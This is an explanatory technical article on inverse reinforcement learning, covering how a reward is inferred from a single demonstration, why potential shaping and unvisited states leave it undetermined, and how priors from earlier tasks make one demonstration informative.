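# Inferring a reward from one demonstration of a new task, and when the inferred reward is robust

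## What does it mean to infer a reward from one demonstration and reuse it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The answer is a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, or each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function and a program finds, largely by trial and error, behaviour that collects a high total score. Researchers have used IRL to model taxi drivers' routes and to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Since the late 2010s, some have worked on the harder problem of inferring the reward for a new task from a single recorded demonstration, then training new behaviour on that reward, possibly after the surroundings have changed.

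### A robot that pushes a mug

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) simulates a Sawyer robot arm that pushes a mug to a target position, with a different target in each task. This example is simple enough to use for introducing all the terms.

The *state* is everything in the scene that affects what happens next, here the positions of the arm and the mug. An *action* is one small movement of the arm. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Friction is part of the dynamics because the same push moves a mug further on glass than on cloth. The *reward function* scores each step. For tasks of this type, Yu and colleagues added the distance from arm to object to the distance from object to target, and used the negative of that sum as the score. If the arm is 10 cm from the mug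 and the mug is 30 cm from the target, the score in centimetres is −40, and the highest possible score is 0.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of a person or program, the *demonstrator*, performing the task. Many papers call the demonstrator the "expert". The total reward along a trajectory is its *return*. The return often gives less weight to later rewards, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value. States, actions, dynamics, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds step by step.

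### Copying the behaviour or inferring the aim

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward, along with behaviour that is optimal for that reward, and has to infer the reward. In the more realistic case, the learner has only a finite set of trajectories instead of the demonstrator's whole policy.

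Inferring a reward from a demonstration is appealing partly because people find rewards hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position, nearby pedestrians and more. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than putting a weight on each of these, which Abbeel and Ng did not trust themselves to do even though they were competent drivers.

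A learner could instead copy the demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, does this by fitting a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state at each recorded step. (IRL can also be used for imitation, but "imitation" here means copying the policy directly.) A policy cloned from demonstrations of pushing the mug on one table learns pushes of the right strength for that table. On a more slippery table those pushes overshoot, although the goal is still to get the mug onto the target.

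Researchers have therefore hoped since the start of IRL that the reward function is, in Ng and Russell's words, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject). Abbeel and Ng repeated the idea in 2004, calling it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. Arora and Doshi explain the reasoning in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function still applies, and if the new environment contains extra states, the learner only has to extend the reward to them.

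Inferring a reward is useful when conditions change after the demonstration. If they stay the same, imitation works well. When Yu and colleagues gave their learners one demonstration of a new mug target, an imitation method averaged a return of −28.1 and their own reward-inferring method −27.2, a difference well within the spread between runs. The demonstrator scored −23.4 and random movement −106.9. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the example of drivers who give demonstrations on a closed test track and a controller that must later drive on city streets. Copying the drivers can be enough on the track, but the learner needs the reward on the streets, where the dynamics or the discount factor may differ.

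Good performance in the original environment also doesn't show that a learner has found the right reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the two distances in the mug task. Any policy that accumulates the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator then earns the same average return, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this fact to guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, but they state that it need not recover the demonstrator's reward.

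### A demonstrator who usually picks the better option

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner must assume something about how behaviour depends on reward. Assuming that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal is brittle. If the demonstrator makes one mistake, the rewards that still fit the demonstration may be useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal.

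Most of the work on single demonstrations assumes instead a *maximum-entropy demonstrator*, which goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered every probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features, and chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the data require. For a trajectory τ with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, the result is

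p(τ) ∝ P(s₁) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp( ∑ₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The first two factors give the probability of the starting state and of each next state given the action. Their product is the likelihood of the trajectory under the dynamics. The last factor is the exponential of the total reward.

If two ways of pushing the mug are equally likely under the dynamics and have returns of 1 and 0, their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the demonstrator picks the better push 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. Returns of 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between returns matters. Doubling the original returns to 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, so the scale of the reward reflects how reliably the demonstrator chooses well.

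IRL now means finding the reward under which the recorded demonstrations are most probable. If a demonstrator takes the better push in 73 out of 100 trials, the estimated gap between the returns is about 1. A single trial is far less informative because it is compatible with any gap, and the fit keeps improving however large the gap in favour of the chosen push becomes.

The model has some empirical support. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with a reward built from 22 counts of road types and turns. On trips not used for fitting, the most probable route under the model overlapped with the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. However, they fitted the model to thousands of trips rather than a single demonstration.

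The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are partly random, it is an approximation, because the exponential factor makes lucky outcomes more probable than the dynamics allow. More recent papers therefore define the demonstrator by the policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy) in its choice of actions. In each state, the odds of choosing one action over another then grow exponentially with the difference in their long-run value. The two definitions agree when the dynamics are deterministic.

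### What changes between the demonstration and the reuse

"Reusing" a reward can mean three things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

A new task may change the goal but not the environment, as when a mug must go to a different spot on the same table. An old reward can't be used directly because it favours the wrong spot. Knowledge from earlier tasks about what rewards in this setting tend to look like can carry over, but the learner still needs some evidence of the new goal.

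The goal can also stay the same while the dynamics change, as when the mug has to reach the old target on a more slippery table. The inferred reward itself then carries over without a new demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this kind of reuse in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a demonstrator who pursues one fixed reward in several environments. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also carry rewards into new environments, but first pool data from many agents who pursue different rewards in the same environment.

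The goal and dynamics can also change together. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) describe each environment by its dynamics (such as friction) and its goal (such as a target speed). The learner must infer a reward for a combination it has never encountered, although it has encountered the dynamics and the goal separately. It also receives a few scattered states from the demonstrator's behaviour in the new combination.

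Yu and colleagues use one demonstration of a new goal in the original environment. In one set of experiments, the environment then stays the same. In another, they change it after the demonstration, for example by moving the barrier in a maze from the left side to the right, and provide no demonstration in the changed environment. Both the goal and the dynamics are then new.

Counting only the one demonstration also leaves out the earlier training. For the mug task, Yu and colleagues first trained their system on 100 other tasks and tested it on 30 new ones. This earlier stage is called *meta-training*, which means learning from many tasks so that the next one takes little data. The tasks form a *task family*, which means they share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. This literature calls such tasks "structurally similar". If every earlier reward depended on the distance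 to some point on the table, the demonstration only has to show which point. One of their test domains, a simulated four-legged "ant", had only two tasks, walking forward and walking backward, so a demonstration only had to show which direction to walk.

For contrast, consider a learner that starts from nothing. Abbeel and Ng proved that, for a reward built from k features, m demonstrations suffice to come within ε of the demonstrator's expected return with probability 1 − δ if

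m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 90% chance of success, m is about 1,500. This bound is a worst case, and far fewer demonstrations are often enough in practice. Still, it gives some idea of how much information the earlier tasks must supply when the new task has only one demonstration. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) compare this use of earlier tasks to the way people can often guess a stranger's goal from one or a few actions, because they have years of experience of how others do similar things.

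### How to tell whether the reward was any good

Researchers evaluate an inferred reward by the behaviour it produces, because comparing it with the true reward number by number is a poor test. Arora and Doshi note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour if they differ in a few critical places.

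The usual procedure is *retraining*, in which the experimenter trains a fresh policy on the inferred reward, often in a changed environment, and scores that policy with the true reward. In the maze with the moved barrier, the policy that Yu and colleagues had learned before the change kept heading for the side that was now blocked and averaged −28.9. A policy retrained on the inferred reward averaged −9.0, against −5.4 for an expert. Even with only one demonstration, retraining took 5.4 million simulated steps, compared with 4 million for training on the true reward.

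*Suboptimality* turns the comparison into a definition. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the inferred one and P for the dynamics of the environment where the learner will act. Let π* be the best policy for r in that environment and π̂ the best policy for r̂. Then

SubOpt(r̂, P) = V(π*, r, P) − V(π̂, r, P)

where V is the expected return of a policy, and both terms use the true reward. Villin and colleagues, whose V includes the bonus for randomness, take the largest value over a whole set of environments, so that a reward counts as transferable only if it does well in the worst of them. In the altered maze the gap to the expert was about 3.7 after retraining and 23.6 for the old policy. These are estimates of suboptimality and not exact values, since a retrained policy can also fall short because the training itself was imperfect. The measure requires the true reward, too. Simulations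 supply it because the experimenter wrote it; with a human demonstrator nobody has it.

A single demonstration records one path to one goal and leaves most states unvisited, so a great many rewards fit it. More demonstrations reduce that problem, but they don't reduce partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited behaviour from one environment can fit several rewards equally well. For example, rewards that differ only by potential shaping fit equally well, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the optimal behaviour.

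## Why does behaviour leave the reward undetermined?

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects the same total and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward is a possible explanation of anything a demonstrator does. Ng and Russell recognised this when they set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The same is true of any constant reward. The Gradient calls some of these answers "just silly", but no amount of optimal behaviour rules them out. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention another uninformative reward, which gives a positive value to the demonstrator's own action in each state and zero to the others. If that value is the same in every state, the demonstrator is optimal, but the reward only restates the policy.

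Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the demonstrator's policy outscores other policies by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the learner, not the demonstrations.

If we assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator, a zero reward can no longer explain every behaviour. Under zero or any other constant reward, such a demonstrator chooses all actions with equal probability, so a constant reward can't explain someone who chooses one action 73% of the time. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has left the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. However, a subtler ambiguity remains even under this assumption.

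### Potential shaping

This ambiguity first came up in work on designing rewards. Designers often add bonuses to a reward so that a program learns faster, and the bonuses sometimes change what it learns to do. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it does best by never arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

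Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step nearer the goal, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. These cancel, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

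To see why this works in general, add up the bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, and everything cancels except the two ends:

∑ₜ γᵗ ( γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term on the right disappears if the episode ends in a state with potential zero, or if it runs forever with a discount factor below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The same holds from any later state, so the differences in long-run value between the available actions don't change either. A maximum-entropy demonstrator's odds of choosing one action over another depend only on those differences, so it behaves as before.

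Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change other than potential shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive constant can make the best policy worse, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potential shaping is useful to a designer because it speeds up learning without side effects. But it also means that someone trying to infer a reward from behaviour can't tell the original reward from the shaped one, because a demonstrator would do the same things with either.

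### Two rooms

In a small example, an agent at a starting point can go left to room L or right to room R. The reward is 1 for being in L and 0 for everything else. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting. A maximum-entropy demonstrator gets a return of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes left 73% of the time.

Suppose L has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0. Going left raises the potential from 0 to 1, so the action "left" gains a point. Leaving L at the end lowers the potential from 1 to 0, so being in L loses the point it had, and the reward has moved from the room to the action. A demonstrator with this shaped reward also goes left 73% of the time, so no number of recordings can distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

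Then somebody swaps what the two actions do, so that "left" leads to R and "right" leads to L. Under the true reward, the best action is now "right". If the learner has stored the shaped reward as a score for each state and action, "left" still scores one point at the start. The best policy for that score goes left, ends up in R and earns a true reward of zero, so its suboptimality is 1, the full reward available.

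The damage occurs because the learner stored the shaping bonus as a score for going "left", not for reaching room L. If the bonus were recomputed for the new dynamics, it would go to "right", which now leads there. But a learner who sees only the demonstrations doesn't know that the score for "left" was a bonus for reaching L, because someone who simply likes going left would have produced the same demonstrations.

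### Every reward that fits

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards are consistent with a maximum-entropy demonstrator whose policy π the learner knows completely. Their result follows from three equations, the *soft Bellman equations*. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the value of being in s, both including the bonus for randomness. With the strength of that bonus set to 1,

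Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log ∑ₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The first equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. The second is a softened maximum, slightly above the value of the best action because it includes a bonus for randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The third converts values into action probabilities. In the two rooms, Q is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and V at the start is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31.

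Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The learner knows π and the dynamics but cannot observe V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state can take V's place. Replacing V with v in the reward formula gives a reward for which Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, the second equation then gives V(s) = v(s), and the third gives π. They also show that with a discount factor below 1, no other value function solves the equations. So for every choice of v, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy.

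With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy determines only 300 independent numbers, 3 per state, because the four action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state. One of them is harmless because it adds the same constant to every reward, but the other 99 can matter when the dynamics change.

In the two rooms, we can choose v freely at the start, L and R. The four choices below all predict that the demonstrator goes left 73% of the time.

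| v at start, L, R | Score for "left", "right" | Score for being in L, R | What the reward favours | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | being in L | right |
| 0.31, 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | staying out of R | right |
| 1.31, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | going left | left |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.31, −1.31 | 0, 0 | doing what the demonstrator did | left |

The last row sets v to zero, so the reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities. The dynamics enter the formula only through v, so this reward does not depend on them. Its maximum-entropy policy in any new environment is the demonstrator's original policy. A learner that chose this reward would have performed IRL correctly, but its policy would be the same as one learned by behavioural cloning.

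Any two rewards in the table differ by a term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is potential shaping averaged over the next states. So within one environment, if a maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy is fully known, shaping is the only ambiguity left in its reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes this geometrically. A policy's expected reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and those frequencies have to balance, because an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it or starts there. Because of this balance, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward and doesn't affect how policies compare.

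According to Cao and colleagues, the reward is undetermined because an action's long-run value combines its immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to. Behaviour reveals only differences in the combined value. Watching the same demonstrator under a second, sufficiently different set of dynamics can separate the two parts.

### When the environment settles the matter

Kim and colleagues found conditions under which one environment is enough to determine the reward. They assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator, deterministic dynamics, a known starting state, a fixed number of steps, and a reward function that doesn't change from step to step.

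With deterministic dynamics, the relative likelihood of two trajectories depends only on the difference between their returns, so unlimited data determine the returns of all trajectories up to a common constant. Kim and colleagues call this *weak identifiability*. They then break the returns down into scores for single steps. Without discounting, each trajectory gives one linear equation, in which its return equals the sum of the unknown scores for each state-action pair, multiplied by how often the trajectory uses that pair. If the possible trajectories are varied enough, these equations determine every score up to one overall constant, which is called *strong identifiability*.

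Suppose a mouse is in a maze whose compartments alternate between red and blue, and it has to move at every step. Adding 5 to the reward in every red compartment and subtracting 5 in every blue one doesn't change the mouse's behaviour. All trajectories of the same length from the same start visit the same number of red compartments, so their returns all shift equally. If the mouse can also sit still, some trajectories spend longer in red than others, and the change in reward can affect its behaviour.

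Kim and colleagues turn this into a general test for environments in which every state and action can eventually lead to every other. The reward is strongly identifiable, given enough steps, exactly when the lengths of all loops have no common divisor greater than 1. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet this condition. Equivalently, there is some fixed number of steps T₀ after which the agent could be in any state taking any action. In that case, 2T₀ steps are enough to make the reward strongly identifiable. They advise a neuroscientist studying mice to build the maze so that the animal can stay still.

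This is consistent with the count of one free number per state, because Cao and colleagues' formula describes a demonstrator with no deadline, who behaves the same way whenever it returns to a state. A demonstrator with a deadline changes its behaviour as time runs out. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters. With two steps left, a mouse that can stay or walk next door reveals how much more the last step is worth in one compartment than in the other. Knowing how behaviour changes near the deadline lets the learner separate immediate from future reward, provided that the reward doesn't change over time. If it does, Cao and colleagues show that the ambiguity returns.

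They also extend the result to environments with random outcomes, provided the actions vary enough in their effects. One of their deterministic examples has three states, where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, which share no divisor greater than 1, and seven steps are enough to determine the reward. The two-room example fails the test because the start and room L can never be reached in the same number of steps.

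Randomness in the environment can also hide the reward completely, because behaviour doesn't reveal preferences about things the demonstrator can't influence. Kim and colleagues imagine an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The demonstrator prefers that state but can't make reaching it more likely, so it acts at random, as it would if every state had the same reward.

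Kim and colleagues expect physics simulations to meet the condition about loops, because they usually have some state of rest that the agent can maintain by applying no force. The assumptions about the demonstrator are harder to satisfy. The demonstrator has to plan for exactly the number of steps the learner believes it has. The learner also needs enough recordings to measure how the demonstrator's choices change towards the end, and one demonstration includes only one choice for each number of steps remaining.

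A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming a state-only reward. In the two rooms this leaves only the first two rows of the table, which both give the right action after the swap. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that with deterministic dynamics, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. Sometimes no state-only reward fits the observed policy, and the learner can then conclude that the assumption is wrong. But in the two rooms a state-only reward always fits, even when the demonstrator just likes going left.

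### What other kinds of data can't detect

The ambiguity depends on what the learner observes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even with an infinite amount of it, for a range of data sources. They let the reward depend on the current state, the action and the next state, which adds an ambiguity they call *S′-redistribution*. Suppose the floor is slippery and "left" leads to L 90% of the time and to R 10% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward for landing in L and subtracting 9 from the reward for landing in R leaves the average unchanged, and the demonstrator's choice depends only on the average. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

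| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Policy of a maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories of a maximum-entropy demonstrator | The same two, and any change to transitions out of the demonstrator's reach |
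| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state; any change to transitions out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; any change to transitions out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Only changes to impossible transitions |

The comparisons in the table come from a person who looks at two recordings and says which is better, making more mistakes the closer the two returns are. The mistakes reveal the size of the gap between the returns. If the person prefers the better recording 73% of the time, for example, the gap is about 1. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the returns. Demonstrators' mistakes are informative for the same reason, since a perfect demonstrator always goes left whether L is worth 1 or 1,000. Skalse and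 colleagues warn that learning from mistakes in this way relies heavily on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly and on seeing each pair many times.

Comparing fragments narrows down the reward so well because a fragment can be a single step, or even no steps. In the two rooms, a judge could compare the step "go left" on its own with doing nothing. The two are worth the same under the true reward, but the step is worth one point more under the shaped reward. Demonstrations never isolate a step like this, because the demonstrator also gets the rewards of later steps.

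How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues group rewards by the data they would produce, and separately by the result the user wants from them. The data are sufficient if all rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result. A maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the original environment, because shaping and S′-redistribution don't change which policies are optimal. Error-free comparisons can be insufficient when outcomes are random, because a learner then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one and needs to know their sizes. If the dynamics change, demonstrations are no longer guaranteed to be sufficient either, as in the swapped-rooms example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly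 argue that a wrong reward is fine for imitation if it helps to reproduce the behaviour, but not for understanding what a person actually wants.

### States the demonstrator never visits

The discussion so far has covered demonstrators whose behaviour the learner knows in every state that matters. A demonstrator who never visits part of the environment creates a second ambiguity, unrelated to shaping.

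Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms is perfect and always goes left. If the reward depends only on the room, R could be worth 0.99 or −1,000. If the reward can also depend on the step, R could even be worth 1,000, as long as the step into it has a reward below −999. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally for optimal demonstrators. Rewards in unvisited states are effectively unconstrained, but the rewards for steps leading there may have to offset them so that leaving the demonstrator's route isn't better than following it.

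A maximum-entropy demonstrator is more helpful because it takes every action with nonzero probability. Given enough time, it visits every state it can reach. Cao and colleagues point out that a learner can then estimate the policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. One endless recording is enough if the demonstrator can get from any state to any other, but if episodes are short, the learner needs many of them.

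A single short demonstration provides much less than that. If the arm and the mug in the pushing task could each be in any of 100 positions, there would be 10,000 states, and a 50-step demonstration would visit at most 51 of them, most only once. Anything the learner infers about the other states comes from its assumptions about what rewards look like.

### What more demonstrations would fix

In the two rooms, the learner estimates the gap in return between left and right as 1 from 100 demonstrations by the maximum-entropy demonstrator, with a standard error of about 0.23. With 10,000 demonstrations, the standard error falls to about 0.02. More demonstrations also provide data on states that the demonstrator can reach but rarely visits. But any given demonstration is equally probable under the true reward and the shaped one, so the learner can't distinguish them however many demonstrations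 it sees.

Villin and colleagues express the difference as curvature. For any change to the reward, they measure how strongly the demonstrator's optimal policy responds in a given environment. The stronger the response, the fewer demonstrations a learner needs to estimate that part of the reward. If the policy doesn't respond, as with potential shaping or rewards in states the demonstrator can't reach, no number of demonstrations from that environment helps. More demonstrations also can't show how much of the behaviour reflects the demonstrator's goals rather than its mistakes, because the learner has to assume this before it starts.

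Demonstrations of earlier tasks can cover states that the new demonstration misses, but they have the same limits. If all the tasks share the same dynamics, adding a shaping term to every reward in the family would leave every demonstration unchanged.

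## How do earlier tasks make a single demonstration informative?

In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe write that infants and adults are good at guessing someone's goal, even from incomplete or ambiguous behaviour. They propose that observers do this by running a model of planning in reverse. Observers know roughly how someone would act for each possible goal, and work out which goal best explains the actions they see.

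A learner can do the same with rewards, and earlier tasks can tell it which rewards to expect. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to combine such prior knowledge with a demonstrator's actions. For a reward r and demonstrations D, Bayes' rule gives

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) × p(r)

The *prior* p(r) is the probability the learner assigns to a reward r before seeing the demonstrations D. The *likelihood* p(D | r) is the probability of the demonstrations if r is the true reward. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all rewards sum to 1, is the *posterior* p(r | D).

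*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard likelihood model in this line of work. This model closely resembles the maximum-entropy demonstrator, except that an action's long-run value assumes optimal behaviour afterwards and includes no bonus for randomness. A separate coefficient sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. The dynamics contribute the same factor to the likelihood of every reward, so they cancel out of this formula, but they are still needed to calculate the values.

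### Ten possible goals

Suppose the earlier tasks show that the robot always pushes the mug to one of ten marked spots, each equally often. The learner then sees a demonstration of five pushes. Each push is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable if the mug belongs on the true spot as if it belongs on any other.

After five steps, the likelihood of the true spot is e⁵ ≈ 148 times that of each of the other nine spots. Its posterior probability is 148 / (148 + 9), or about 94%.

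Suppose one of the rivals lies further along the same path, so a demonstrator heading there would make the same five pushes. That rival's likelihood is also 148 times that of each of the remaining eight, so the true spot's probability is 148 / (148 + 148 + 8), or about 49%.

| Steps seen | True spot, if every step counts against all nine rivals | True spot, if one rival predicts the same steps |
|---|---|---|
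| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 32% |
| 3 | 69% | 42% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |
| 5 | 94% | 49% |

More steps of the same kind would bring the right-hand column closer to 50% but never above it. The demonstrator could break the tie by doing something that distinguishes the two spots, such as stopping at the nearer one. An unequal prior would also break it. If the nearer spot had been the goal nine times as often as the farther one in earlier tasks, it would get nine tenths of their combined probability. But that preference would come entirely from those tasks, and a longer recording of the shared path wouldn't test it.

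The demonstration in this example is informative mostly because there are only ten candidates. If the mug could belong on any of 10,000 spots, the same five steps would give the true one a probability of about 1.5%. Getting back to 94% would take twelve steps, and each step would have to be evidence against all 9,999 other spots. That is unrealistic, because a demonstrator heading for a neighbouring spot would make almost the same pushes.

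However, restricting the goal to ten spots prevents the learner from inferring any other spot from a demonstration. Every other spot has a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. If the demonstrator pushes the mug to an eleventh spot, and the pushes resemble those for one of the original ten, the learner can become 94% sure of the wrong goal.

### Learning the prior as well as the reward

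A researcher can also write a prior by hand, but a generic one leaves much of the reward uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues tested their method, QVIRL, on 100 random 8 × 8 grids with a randomly drawn reward for each state. The learner received five five-step demonstrations, covering at most 25 of the 64 states. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, the policy for QVIRL's average inferred reward scored 71. A much slower method that samples from the exact posterior scored 75, so most of the shortfall came from missing information rather than QVIRL's approximations.

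Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, instead let the learner estimate the prior from the tasks themselves. Each task has its own reward and demonstrations, and all the rewards come from a common prior that the learner doesn't know. The researcher chooses a *hyperprior*, a probability distribution over possible priors. Demonstrations of one task then affect the learner's estimates for the others, because they change its beliefs about the shared prior.

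Their simplest algorithm draws many candidate priors from the hyperprior. From each candidate, it draws a reward for every task and a number for how reliably the demonstrator acts. It then computes each task's best long-run action values and calculates how probable all the demonstrations would be. Draws that make the demonstrations more probable get more weight in the final average.

In one experiment, the learner saw a single 50-step demonstration of each of 20 randomly generated tasks. A learner that assumed one common reward for all tasks could produce policies better than the demonstrator's. The multitask model did clearly better still, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the common-reward learner slowly got worse. The test favoured the multitask model because Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated the tasks from a three-level model of the same kind. They also scored the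 learner on the tasks it had seen demonstrated, not on a new one.

The main obstacle to this approach was computation. A random draw gets much weight only if it fits every demonstration, so most draws are wasted when there is a lot of data. Many Bayesian methods also solve a full planning problem for each candidate reward. QVIRL avoids this by inferring the long-run value of each action, then calculating the reward from those values in one step. This let Bajgar and colleagues train on raw images from two Atari games. With 20 demonstrations of Pong, QVIRL's policy averaged 19.7 points, about the same as the 20.0 of a strong non-Bayesian method. QVIRL removes much of the obstacle for single tasks, but it doesn't learn its prior from other tasks.

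### Pulling each reward towards the average

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged the 2011 model intractable even for moderately large problems. They replaced the full distribution over rewards with a single estimate for each task and a penalty for straying from the others. Suppose the reward for task i is a weighted sum of features, with weights θᵢ, and let θ̄ be the average of the weights over all tasks. The learner chooses θᵢ to maximise

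∑ⱼ log P(τᵢⱼ) − (λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

The first part is the usual maximum-entropy fit to the demonstrations τᵢⱼ of task i. The second part is λ/2 times the squared distance between the task's weights and the average. (Gleave and Habryka write the penalty with a plus sign in their loss, but their gradient subtracts it, as the method requires.) The average isn't known in advance, so the learner uses the mean of its current estimates and updates that mean as the estimates change.

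This penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred on the average and with variance 1/λ. In the two-room example, let θ be the reward of room L minus that of room R. Without a prior, one demonstration of going left gives no finite estimate of θ. If the family average is 1 and λ = 1, the best estimate is about 1.2 after a demonstration of going left and 0.4 after a demonstration of going right, so L is still estimated to be the better room in both cases. With a weaker prior, λ = 0.1, the two estimates are 2.1 and −1.2, so a single demonstration of going right is enough to make R the better room.

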